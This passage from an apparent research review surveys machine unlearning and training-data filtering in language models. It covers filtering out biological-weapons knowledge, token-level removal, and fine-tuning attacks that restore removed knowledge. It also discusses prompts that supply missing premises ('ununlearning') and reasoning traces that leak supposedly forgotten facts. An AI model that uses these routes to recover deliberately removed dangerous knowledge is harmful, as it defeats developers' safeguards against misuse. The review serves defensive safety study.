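Retraining could fail for these reasons, but they don't show how often a model rebuilds what its developer left out. The experiments on data filtering are more encouraging than the examples above.

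O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. To build the filters, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.4% of the main training data. A gentler version used a trained classifier to review the documents flagged in the data for the last stage of training and cleared almost half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

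O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on this test by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which a model has to judge each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Filtering made little difference on general tests, which included school and college biology.

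The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. The researchers trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the models resisted this far better than models protected by other means. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the best method for suppressing knowledge in a finished model, but it restored none of the knowledge missing from the filtered models. This is what one would expect if the suppressed models still held the knowledge and the filtered models had never learned it.

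O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not a lot for a determined attacker, who could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think good training text might be harder to get than the extra steps. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover only harmless material close to the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked so well here because scientific knowledge of this kind is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents. They don't expect it to work as well against tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. The breadth of the filter probably helped too. Deleting one fact about Carlos may achieve nothing, but this filter removed a whole subject, including many of the premises along with the conclusions.

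Anthropic found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, prose, code, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that the experiment had little room to show a larger effect, and the researchers didn't test whether further training or a helpful prompt would restore the lost accuracy.

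One of Chen and colleagues' failures shows how hard it is to find the documents to remove. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions, was the best of six classifiers at sorting test documents. But when they used it as a second check on the documents that the smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ from the test documents, which a model had written.

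Other leading developers have said that they filter their training data for safety. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained in any detail what or how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

### Removing words instead of documents

Documents often mix dangerous and harmless sentences, so Rathi and Radford tried filtering individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. In one version of the method, the medical words stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces the words.

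The second version worked best. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were deleted instead, the equivalent fraction was only about 1/30. Models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. When asked about health, they made false claims, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

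This is good evidence that models can't easily reconstruct the removed knowledge from what remains. The models kept most of their biology, one of the subjects closest to medicine, but still couldn't answer the medical questions. They did retain medicine as a category, since a simple classifier reading their internal representations could tell medical words from other words almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model. But it was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models had learned to recognise medicine as unfamiliar, which would also explain why they were easier to train to refuse medical questions.

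Filtering resisted attempts to restore the knowledge better than unlearning did. For the largest models, an attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to undo the strongest token filter as to undo RMU, a leading method of unlearning after training. Undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as much. In every case, though, the attacker could retrain the model to match the unfiltered one, and larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training.

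Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that their classifier detects text about medicine, whereas they want to remove any text that makes a model better at medicine. The two overlap heavily, but some text makes a model better at medicine without being about medicine. The medical information in that text is latent, and a filter that classifies each word by its subject will leave it in.

Filtering also produces a single model with fixed gaps, which is a drawback for users such as a vaccine laboratory that might have good reason to want the virology knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method, developed with the research company AE Studio, that adds a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text changes only the virology group. The developer can later delete that group or leave it in for trusted users.

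In tests on seven sizes of model, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the data, and resisted retraining about as well. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not what anyone could do with them. They also warn that, as with school chemistry, some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either approach to separate them.

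All of these models are small by current standards, and the tests mostly measured what they could recall or predict. None of the experiments gave a strong model plenty of time to work out the medicine it had never read from the biology left in its training data. Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering gets more effective with scale is encouraging, but it comes from models too small to reason much. Filtering might leave a bigger gap in what a larger model can recall, but that model might still be much better at filling the gap by reasoning.

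### Models that stop at a date

A model trained only on old text offers a more direct test. Later discoveries are missing from its training data, but some of them may follow from what people already knew. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, general relativity was latent in the physics of 1911, at least for that model.

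*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) quotes this question and presents a model that could help answer others like it. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. The cutoff largely worked. When the researchers gave talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, it was worse at predicting the wording for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s.

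Some facts from after 1930 still got into Talkie, which can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of the laws he signed. The model could not plausibly have deduced the New Deal from the newspapers of 1930. Levine and colleagues attribute these facts to leaks from modern documents with the wrong date, or from old books with a modern introduction or footnotes. Newer text-recognition models also sometimes insert modern facts when they transcribe an old page.

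More modern information leaked in when the researchers trained talkie to hold a conversation. They avoided modern chat transcripts and started from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and guides to letter writing, but then used a modern Claude model to grade talkie's replies. After this training, the smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles.

These leaks make any claim of rediscovery hard to assess, because a leaked fact and a deduced fact look the same in a model's answer. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests its own model's recall of 2,344 historical events and treats correct answers about events after the cutoff as signs of leakage. This is reasonable for wars and elections, which nobody could deduce from earlier documents, but doing the same for a theorem or a physical law would assume that the model had not deduced it. The paper also points out that a correct answer about an event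 before the cutoff may come from a leaked modern account of it.

So far the results on discovery are modest. Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could write programs in Python, which was created decades later, after seeing a few examples in the prompt. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few, and larger models solved more. Every correct program was one simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. The researchers take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions, which seems fair, although the prompt supplied almost all the rest of the code.

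Another project, GPT-1900, comes closer to Hassabis's question. Its developers trained a model on old text and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, to teach it to reason about observations that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. The page for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, reports a score of 0.58 on a physics evaluation and refers readers to a later version that did better.

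This does not show that the model rediscovered modern physics. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the page for a related model, states that the project's standard base model was trained on some data from after 1900, and the version that scored 0.58 seems to be built on that base model. Also, whoever decides which explanations to reward knows the modern answer, so hundreds of rounds of reward can steer a model towards it even if no training document contains it.

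In these experiments, no model clearly derived a major later discovery from earlier text alone. This doesn't rule out the possibility, because a model with 3 or 13 billion parameters trained on badly scanned books is weak at reasoning. Levine and colleagues plan much larger models.

An easier alternative would be to tell a modern model to pretend it knows nothing from after 1930. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is connected to the question only by cause and effect. For example, a model may avoid mentioning a bank's later collapse and still advise its user to withdraw their money.

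### Supplying the missing premises

Even if a developer filters perfectly and the model can't rebuild the missing fact, a user can bring in information through the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, call this *ununlearning*. They define it as using the prompt to teach a model something that its developer had removed or that it never learned. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ is the model after unlearning, and $\hat{X}$ is the forbidden material, then the attacker is looking for a prompt such that

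$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

In other words, with the right prompt, the new model behaves on the forbidden material much as the old one did.

In their example, a cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is something big and striped that gallops. Suppose tigers are a forbidden subject, and the developer removes them completely by training a model on data that never mentions them. The model still learns the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped". A user can tell it that a "tiger" is a big striped cat, and it can then reason about tigers. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" or "striped", and the model would then lack a concept it needs for zebras.

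In the notation for deep unlearning, where $K \setminus U$ is what remains after the deletion, a prompt that adds a set of facts $P$ can make the target $t$ derivable again:

$$t \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R) \quad\text{but}\quad t \in \Omega((K \setminus U) \cup P,\; R)$$

A deletion can therefore be deep and still fail when someone types in the right facts. No deletion is safe against every possible $P$, because $P$ could be the target itself. That case is harmless, since the user learns nothing new. The worrying cases are those in which $P$ is easy to find and the model supplies most of what is still needed to reach the target.

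O'Brien and colleagues tested a simple version of this with their filtered models. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Adding a suppression method to the filtering stopped them from using the abstract, but that combination failed too once an attacker had also trained the model on the subject. The researchers had designed the questions so that anyone could answer them from the abstract, so the test shows that filtered models can use what they read, but not how far they could reason from it.

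A user who has the abstract may still need a model to understand it. One could object that such a user doesn't need the model, and O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which people can also use directly. Bogen and colleagues, however, describe a user who has a dangerous recipe from somewhere else and asks a model to explain the parts they can't follow, or to fill in one missing detail that is innocuous on its own. Filtering makes a model less useful for this, because the model has less information about the subject, but the user may only need general scientific knowledge.

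Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to forbid a subject will need to keep checking prompts and outputs, however well they have cleaned the training data. Shumailov and colleagues don't expect these checks to be perfect, because whether a question is dangerous can depend on what the user asked before, and a refusal can itself reveal which of several recipes is the dangerous one.

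The ability to learn from a prompt can also help a developer who controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without the dangerous material and letting it look the material up only when it is working for a trusted user. This wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download, because its users can supply whatever documents they like.

Shumailov and colleagues limit their argument to forbidden subjects, not privacy, but Carlos has a similar problem. Suppose the company deletes the data about the party and the train and retrains from scratch. A neighbour who has heard that Carlos will be at Susan's house on Thursday can type that in and ask which city he will be in. The model can answer because its training data still includes where Susan lives. The company has kept its promise to delete Carlos's data, and the model has supplied only a fact about Susan.

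## Removing an inferable fact from a trained model

To grant Carlos's request, a company will usually adjust its existing model instead of retraining it. Someone first has to work out which facts to remove, such as the party and the train. An algorithm then has to remove those facts from the model and keep the rest, which current algorithms do badly even when given the right list of facts.

### Training a model to forget

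Ordinary training lowers the *loss*, which for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the training text. *Gradient ascent*, the simplest unlearning algorithm, runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x;\, \theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after $t$ steps, $x$ is a text in the forget set, $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Each step makes $x$ less probable.

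The loss in this formula has no upper limit, so gradient ascent keeps raising it after the model has lost the fact. It also lowers the probability of every word in "Carlos arrives in Philadelphia by train on Thursday", although most of those words are harmless. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers and gives such irrelevant words as a reason why simple methods often damage a model's general abilities.

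*Negative preference optimisation*, or NPO, adds a brake. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. If $r$ is the probability that the model now gives to a text divided by the probability that the original gave it, NPO minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where researchers usually set $\beta$ to 0.1. Differentiating this shows that each step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r$ is 1, the multiplier is 1, and the two algorithms do the same thing. Suppose the model then comes to give each word of a ten-word sentence a tenth of its original probability. Now $r$ is $10^{-10}$ and the multiplier has dropped to 0.18, so the algorithm pushes much less hard on a sentence it has already made very unlikely.

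Many versions of both algorithms also train the model normally on a sample of the retain set, to repair damage as it occurs. The *task vector* approach instead trains a copy of the model on the forget set until it overfits. The difference between the copy's parameters and the original's is roughly the direction the parameters move when the model learns those texts, so subtracting some multiple of it from the original should make the model unlearn them.

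### One fact from a family tree

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested whether four unlearning algorithms achieve deep unlearning. The algorithms were gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and Who's Harry Potter, which lowers the probability of words that an overtrained copy of the model favours. They trained four existing models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on the 700 facts in their dataset of fictitious families, then tried to remove 55 of the family relationships, one at a time.

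They scored each attempt in two ways. If $U$ is the set of facts that the model lost and $\mathcal{M}$ contains all the minimal removal sets for the target, then

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^* \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

*Recall* is the share of a minimal removal set that the algorithm removed, measured on the set it came closest to completing. *Accuracy* is the share of facts outside that set that the model retains. In the four-fact example about Carlos, the minimal removal sets are {party, train} and {city, street, train}. An algorithm that removes the party and the city has removed half of the first set and a third of the second, so its recall is 1/2. It should have kept the city and the street but kept only the street, so its accuracy is also 1/2.

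No algorithm reached 0.8 on both measures with any of the four models. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest. When its recall was at least 0.8, the model kept 77% of the other facts on average, so hiding a single relationship also removed roughly 160 facts out of 700. Most of the lost facts were closely related to the target. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80% of the facts about jobs, birthplaces and birth years, but only about 60% of those about family.

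The recall standard of 0.8 is also lenient. Any deletion that makes the target underivable contains a whole minimal removal set, so its recall is 1. At a recall of 0.8, the target can therefore still be derived from the facts left in the model, unless the random search for removal sets missed the one that the algorithm had fully deleted. Removing only the target was much easier, and gradient ascent could do it with little loss of accuracy.

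The two Llama models did better than the two smaller models, though all four are small by current standards. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts depend on each other, so removing one fact also weakens the facts that support it.

### Facts that a model half knows

Wu and colleagues treat each fact as either known or unknown and each inference as certain. Real models hold facts with varying confidence. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore attach a confidence to every fact. They turn a fact into a question with the options "yes", "no" and "unknown", and read off the probability that the model gives to each. They first calibrate these probabilities, so that a model that is 90% confident is right about 90% of the time. Then they compute the entropy

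$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it is evenly split between two options. A fact counts as known if the model answers "yes" with an entropy of at most 1.

After unlearning, they start from the subject of the target and look for chains of up to three known facts that lead to its object. They take the candidate facts from YAGO3-10, a public database of more than a million facts drawn mainly from Wikipedia. A stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, acts as the judge. It receives all the facts found for one target, along with the model's confidence in each, and rates from 0 to 5 how surely someone could infer the target from them. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the network of facts left in the model, $e$ is the target and $f$ is the judge's rating, unlearning succeeds at level $\gamma$ when

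$$f(\mathcal{G}, e) \le \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the highest rating that the developer will accept.

Wei and colleagues applied five algorithms to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 200 targets for each model. They scored effectiveness as the average fraction by which the judge's rating fell. In most cases this score was at least 20% lower than the score from a test of the target alone, and in more than half it was over 30% lower. With one version of NPO on Llama, the score dropped from 0.18 to 0.01.

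In one case, the fact to be removed was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model's confidence in this fact was too low for it to count as known. But the model retained the claims that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred the removed fact from these. The inference is a guess, since the firm could have designed a different building for the same owner. It would not count under the rules that Wu and colleagues used, though a journalist might well find it good enough to follow up.

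The algorithms that did well on the stricter test mostly did so by causing wider damage. One raised the score on Llama to 0.90, but the model then gave its original answer to only 18% of questions about nearby facts that had no bearing on the target. Among the versions that left at least 80% of those answers unchanged, the best score was 0.59.

A judge model trained on Wikipedia may have learned who designed Brookfield Place. If it used that knowledge, it would rate the target as inferable regardless of what the unlearned model still contained, and unlearning would look less effective than it is. Wei and colleagues therefore instructed the judge to use only the facts supplied. They checked its explanations for 50 targets and found that it had followed the instruction every time. They also hid some of the facts at random and found that the judge's ratings agreed closely with those of three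 PhD students. Where the judge gave a higher rating, it had often found a route through 50 to 100 facts that the students had missed.

These checks are reasonable but not conclusive. A model's explanation may leave out something that influenced its rating, and the students may have recognised some of the buildings too. Replacing the names with invented ones would be a stricter test.

### Cutting the cheapest set of facts

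A developer who finds that a target fact is still inferable has to work out what else to remove. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang and colleagues proposed a three-stage minimum-cut method for working this out from the model itself.

The first is a search. To hide the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, the method prompts the model for facts about Ron and collects every person or thing named in the answer. It also uses the Jacobian lens, a technique for translating the vectors in a model's middle layers into words, to find names that the model represented internally but left out of its answer. For each name, it queries the model about whether and how that person is related to Ron. It then repeats the process from each of those people, and at the last permitted step it queries the model only about whether they have a connection to Ginny.

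The method then prunes these chains. A chain of facts from Ron to Ginny doesn't necessarily imply that they are siblings, since they also share friends, teachers and a school. A language model therefore checks whether the facts in each chain together support the target, again using only those facts. The method also drops any chain containing a fact in which the model has too little confidence.

The last stage chooses what to cut. Suppose two chains remain, one through the father, Arthur, and one through the mother, Molly, and the model has these confidences:

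| Fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.95 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.90 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.90 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.70 |

The cut with the lowest total weight, 1.60, removes Arthur's link to Ginny and Molly's link to Ginny. The developer adds these two facts to the target and gives all three to an ordinary unlearning algorithm, such as NPO. If the algorithm works, the model will no longer be able to identify Ginny's parents. That loss may be acceptable for fictional characters, but it would be strange to remove the names of a real person's parents because her brother had asked for privacy.

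With Google's Gemma 4 31B, the search found at least one valid chain for 76% of the targets when it used only the model's answers, and for 93% when it also used the lens to look into the middle layers. For Qwen3.5 27B, the figures were 91% and 96%.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on the Harry Potter novels, using the 100 facts with the most supporting chains as targets for each model. This is how Gemma did with a version of NPO that also trains on a retain set:

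| What they removed | Facts in the forget set | Effectiveness | Nearby knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Targets and every supporting fact found | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 |

Removing every supporting fact almost maximised effectiveness, but the model then gave its original answer to only a fifth of questions about nearby facts. The minimum cut preserved most of that knowledge but raised effectiveness much less. It worked better on Qwen, where it raised effectiveness from 0.555 to 0.883 and reduced nearby knowledge only from 0.948 to 0.891.

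Some of Qwen's improvement came from more training. Enlarging the target-only forget set to the same number of examples as the minimum cut raised its effectiveness to 0.716, which accounts for about half of the gain. The rest presumably came from choosing the right facts.

The method also became less effective as the number of targets grew. Averaged over five algorithms, effectiveness on Qwen was 0.99 with 50 targets, 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues think the search may have found a smaller share of the chains for the additional targets. A company that receives thousands of requests would have to test whether the decline continues.

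### What the effectiveness score measures

Wang and colleagues' score measures how far the model lost confidence in the premises. Nobody in this experiment tried to infer the target after unlearning, whereas Wei and colleagues asked a judge to infer it. Wang and colleagues treat a chain as only as strong as its weakest fact, so a chain scores 1 if the model answers a multiple-choice question about any of its facts wrongly. Otherwise, its score is the fraction by which confidence in its weakest fact fell. They average the scores over all the chains for a target, then over all the targets.

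Deep unlearning requires every supporting chain to fail, so a score averaged across chains can be high while the target fact remains easy to infer. If a fact has ten supporting chains and the algorithm completely breaks nine of them, the score is 0.9, but anyone can still derive the fact from the tenth.

A model can also score well because unlearning has broken it. Removing every supporting fact from Gemma with plain gradient ascent gave a perfect score of 1.000, but the model then scored zero on both nearby knowledge and a general reasoning test. A wrong answer counts as a broken chain, so a model that can't answer anything is scored as having forgotten everything. The effectiveness scores therefore mean little without the scores for retained knowledge.

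The score also misses chains that nobody has found. Wang and colleagues built a reference network of 4,122 facts from the seven novels and counted only chains from it in which the original model assigned high enough confidence to the facts. This list is thorough for a closed fictional world, but no one could compile a similar one for a private person. The confidence filter may leave gaps too. Wei and colleagues found that unlearning looked more effective when they counted only high-confidence facts, because lower-confidence facts had also helped the judge infer the target.

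In some cases unlearning made the premises stronger. When Wang and colleagues trained a small LoRA add-on instead of the whole of Qwen and removed only the targets, three of the five algorithms had negative scores, the lowest being −0.643. A negative score means that the model's increased confidence in some chains outweighed any chains the algorithm broke. With the minimum cut, the algorithm that had scored lowest rose to 0.548, though one of the five still scored slightly below zero.

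### Other wordings and other questions

Even a fact on the forget list may survive in a form that the list doesn't contain. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) compared 13 unlearning methods on two older models, partly with invented facts about fictitious authors. Because the facts were invented, the researchers could also train a model that had never seen the ones to be forgotten. That model gave the correct answers a probability of 15%, adjusted for length. After unlearning with the best of the 13 methods, the probability was still 79%.

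The methods were set to preserve a similar amount of other knowledge, which probably made the unlearning gentler than it could have been. The models also assigned probabilities of up to 17% to paraphrases of the forgotten answers. This is harder to interpret without the same figure for a model that never saw the facts, but it fits the rest of the evidence. Gradient ascent trains a model not to produce particular strings of words, but the same fact can be worded in many ways.

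The researchers then took a model that had undergone gradient ascent and checked how highly each layer ranked the first word of the correct answer as the next word. The word rose quickly through the ranking in the middle layers, as if the model were still recalling the fact. Their own method, PerMU, is meant to disrupt this recall. It adds random noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model can no longer identify who the question is about, and then trains the model towards the sort of answer it gives with the noise added. PerMU reduced the 79% to 39%, still well above the 15% for the model that was never trained on the facts.

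Some questions can be answered by inference from a forgotten fact. Suppose a model has unlearned that a man named Louis Joseph was a citizen of France. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* tests whether it can still name the continent where he held citizenship. A model that answers "Europe" may have retained "France" in some form, though it might also have learned the continent separately.

The results depended heavily on the form of the question. On Llama 3.1 8B, task vectors reduced accuracy by 59% on direct questions and 64% on two-step chains like the one about Louis Joseph, but by only 28% on questions that required modus tollens. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on modus tollens by 89% and was least effective on questions that a model can answer by ruling out the alternatives, where it reduced accuracy by 33%. A newer method that changes the model's attention increased accuracy on modus ponens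 by 55%. A developer who tests only one form of inference could therefore approve a model that fails badly on another.

A question can also leave out the person's name. In *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026), a model reads one fact about an unnamed person and has to choose another fact about the same person from several options. It usually has to work out who the person is, which makes the task harder than answering a question that includes the name, even for recent models. GPT-5.4's accuracy on less famous actors fell by 21 percentage points when the name was missing.

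Maharjan and Liu then applied three unlearning methods to Qwen3 8B, using people about whom it had originally answered every question correctly. The model got worse at answering direct questions, but it still chose the right fact 58% to 69% of the time when the question didn't name the person. In about 90% of cases, it wrote the supposedly forgotten name in its reasoning. Unlearning had weakened the model's ability to recall the facts from the name, but it could still recall the name from the facts.

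For less famous people, the model never wrote the name but still chose correctly 60% to 90% of the time. Maharjan and Liu attribute this to associations between the facts themselves. Llama 3 8B did lose most of its ability to link the facts, but it also became much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the forgetting was hardly selective.

### Reasoning that brings the answer back

Models that reason in writing before they answer pose a further difficulty, because they may unlearn an answer but keep the reasoning that leads to it. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on questions about fictitious authors, each with an answer and the reasoning behind it. They then tried several ways of making the model forget 1% of the questions, and scored forgetting separately for the answers and the reasoning, from 0 (nothing forgotten) to 1 (everything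 forgotten).

One approach trained the model to answer "I don't know" but left its reasoning unchanged. It scored 0.92 for the answers and 0.08 for the reasoning. The model would write out the material it was supposed to forget, then answer "I don't know". This might be enough to pass a test based only on answers, but anyone who can read the reasoning can still learn the fact.

With gradient ascent, unlearning the reasoning alone worked better than unlearning the answers alone, scoring 0.57 for the answers rather than 0.37. Yoon and colleagues explain that the model needs the intermediate steps to reach the answer, so disrupting those steps removes both. This resembles hiding a latent fact by deleting one of its premises.

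The forgotten answer could also return when the model didn't reason. Yoon and colleagues forced the model to skip its reasoning, or to begin with a remark that it could answer without much thought. After one unlearning method, the model had seemed to forget completely, but it now gave much of the forgotten content. The unlearning had apparently taught the model to reason its way to a refusal, so without the reasoning it no longer refused. A tester therefore has to try the model with its reasoning on and off.

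The experiment used only one model, which was trained on reasoning written by GPT-4o. The facts were also stated outright in the training data. A latent fact like Carlos's whereabouts might be easier to recover with reasoning and harder to recover without it, since models are poor at combining obscure facts in a single step.

### How the model learned the fact

How hard a fact is to remove depends partly on the texts the model learned it from. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) kept the facts the same and varied the wording of the training texts. They gradually increased the strength of the unlearning and recorded how quickly each model lost the target facts and the facts it was meant to keep. Their score is 0.5 when a model loses both at the same rate and higher when it loses the targets faster.

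Facts that a model had learned from three paraphrases were generally easier to remove than facts it had learned from one sentence. Removal worked as well or better after training on paraphrases in 44 of 48 comparisons. This is surprising because the paraphrases also taught the facts more thoroughly. On wordings it hadn't seen, Llama 2 7B gave the right completion a probability of 0.68 after learning from paraphrases and 0.47 after learning from single sentences. Perhaps a model that has seen several wordings stores something closer to the fact itself, which the removal algorithm can target more easily than one memorised sentence.

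Facts that shared a passage with others were much harder to remove. One training text says that Richard Perry was born in Maryland in 1956, works as an airline pilot, is married to Parker Ross and has four children. To remove the marriage but keep the job, the algorithm has to separate facts that the model learned together. For requests like this, scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.61, and most were close to 0.5, so the model lost the facts it should have kept about as fast as the target facts. Scores improved when a request covered everything about a person, and when each fact in the passage had its own sentence.

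This is a particular problem for removing latent facts. The premises that expose Carlos are likely to appear in texts about other things, such as a message that mentions Susan's street while discussing who will bring the cake. So a minimal removal set will often include one fact from a passage but not the facts around it. A larger set that follows document boundaries might be easier to remove, and removing it might even do less damage.

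The researchers advise developers to identify facts that people may later want removed, and to rewrite the training texts to separate those facts from the rest. They tested this only on models given additional training, not on models trained from scratch. Developers would also have to guess what people will object to. The researchers note that one celebrity may want a model to forget the family details on their Wikipedia page, while another is happy for it to keep them.

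## Abstract concepts, which no list of examples captures

Carlos's request is hard to grant, but its meaning is clear. The sentence "Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday" is either true or false, and an engineer can in principle list the groups of facts that imply it. Other requests concern concepts that no single true-or-false sentence expresses. An illustrator may want to remove their style from a model, a film studio may want to remove Spiderman, and a developer may want to remove toxicity. Bogen and colleagues call these higher-order concepts, which are complex combinations of stated and unstated information.

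Deep unlearning requires that a target fact $t$ no longer follow from the remaining facts. Cubism can't be $t$, because it isn't a claim and so no facts can imply it. Even if an engineer removed every fact about Cubism, such as who founded it and when, an image generator might still paint a guitar as flat, overlapping planes.

Concepts don't have supporting sets either. Three distances are enough to identify Paris, but a model doesn't learn Cubism from any particular set of three paintings, or even three thousand. It learns a little from each painting, poster and album cover in the style, and a little from ordinary pictures of guitars. Deleting any one of these images changes almost nothing, so nobody can identify a minimal removal set, in which every deletion is necessary.

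People also disagree about what a concept covers. Some would call a slur toxic even when a court report quotes it, and others wouldn't. Two engineers told to remove toxicity could delete different documents without either making a mistake. In Carlos's case they might also remove different documents, but both could check whether his whereabouts could still be inferred from the remaining ones.

Some concepts, such as "truth" and "personhood", are also too useful to remove. A model without the concept of a person couldn't make sense of a sentence about Carlos, or of most other sentences. Hardly anyone would want to remove that concept, but removing the concepts people do want gone causes the same problem on a smaller scale.

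### Deleting Spiderman

Suppose a company retrains an image generator to remove Spiderman. It might delete only the copyrighted pictures it can identify, such as film stills and comic panels. Bogen and colleagues point out that this leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. It may leave parodies too. A model can still learn from these images what the suit looks like and what people call it.

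The company could instead delete everything that contributes to the character, including, according to Bogen and colleagues, comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. The new model probably wouldn't draw Spiderman, but it also couldn't draw a tarantula, a French flag or a postman. A broad filter did work for biological threats, but documents on that subject share distinctive technical terms, whereas red, blue and human figures appear in all kinds of pictures.

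Between these extremes, the company could delete every picture in which someone would recognise Spiderman, including costumes and parodies. This is probably what most people would mean. Someone would still have to decide whether to delete a picture of a child in red and blue pyjamas, or of another superhero in similar colours. A model that can still draw tight suits, webs and masks may also be able to draw Spiderman from a user's description, much as Shumailov and colleagues' user describes a forbidden tiger as a big striped cat.

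Researchers who use a retrained model as their standard must also choose what to leave out of its training data. An unlearning method might match a model trained without the film stills but fall well short of one trained without the costumes. The claim that a method works as well as retraining therefore means little unless the researchers specify what they left out.

Suppression doesn't avoid the problem because, as with Carlos's whereabouts, a filter that blocks Spiderman has to recognise him. The company's system would probably still contain him even if the generator no longer did. A filter broad enough to catch every version would probably also block parodies and other superheroes in similar colours. A narrower filter might catch outputs that resemble one picture of a character but miss those that resemble another.

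### Mickey Mouse in personal photographs

The openly licensed image generator that could still draw Mickey Mouse is one of the CommonCanvas models, and it is a real case of a deletion that was too narrow. Its developers used only pictures under Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work on certain conditions. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), they had about 70 million such pictures. Their dataset was less than 3% of the size of LAION, a collection often used to train image generators. Even so, human judges rated the largest CommonCanvas model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2, a well-known generator.

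Bogen and colleagues treat CommonCanvas as an example of retraining from scratch, because its training data contain no unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. He appears there only in personal photographs, but the model still produced a recognisable picture of him from the prompt "Mickey Mouse".

Checking licences doesn't remove a character from the training data, because a photographer can license a holiday photograph that shows Mickey Mouse. The result isn't evidence that a model can infer his appearance without training on images of him, since Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that the training process had access to his image. His appearance was observable information that the licence check wasn't designed to find.

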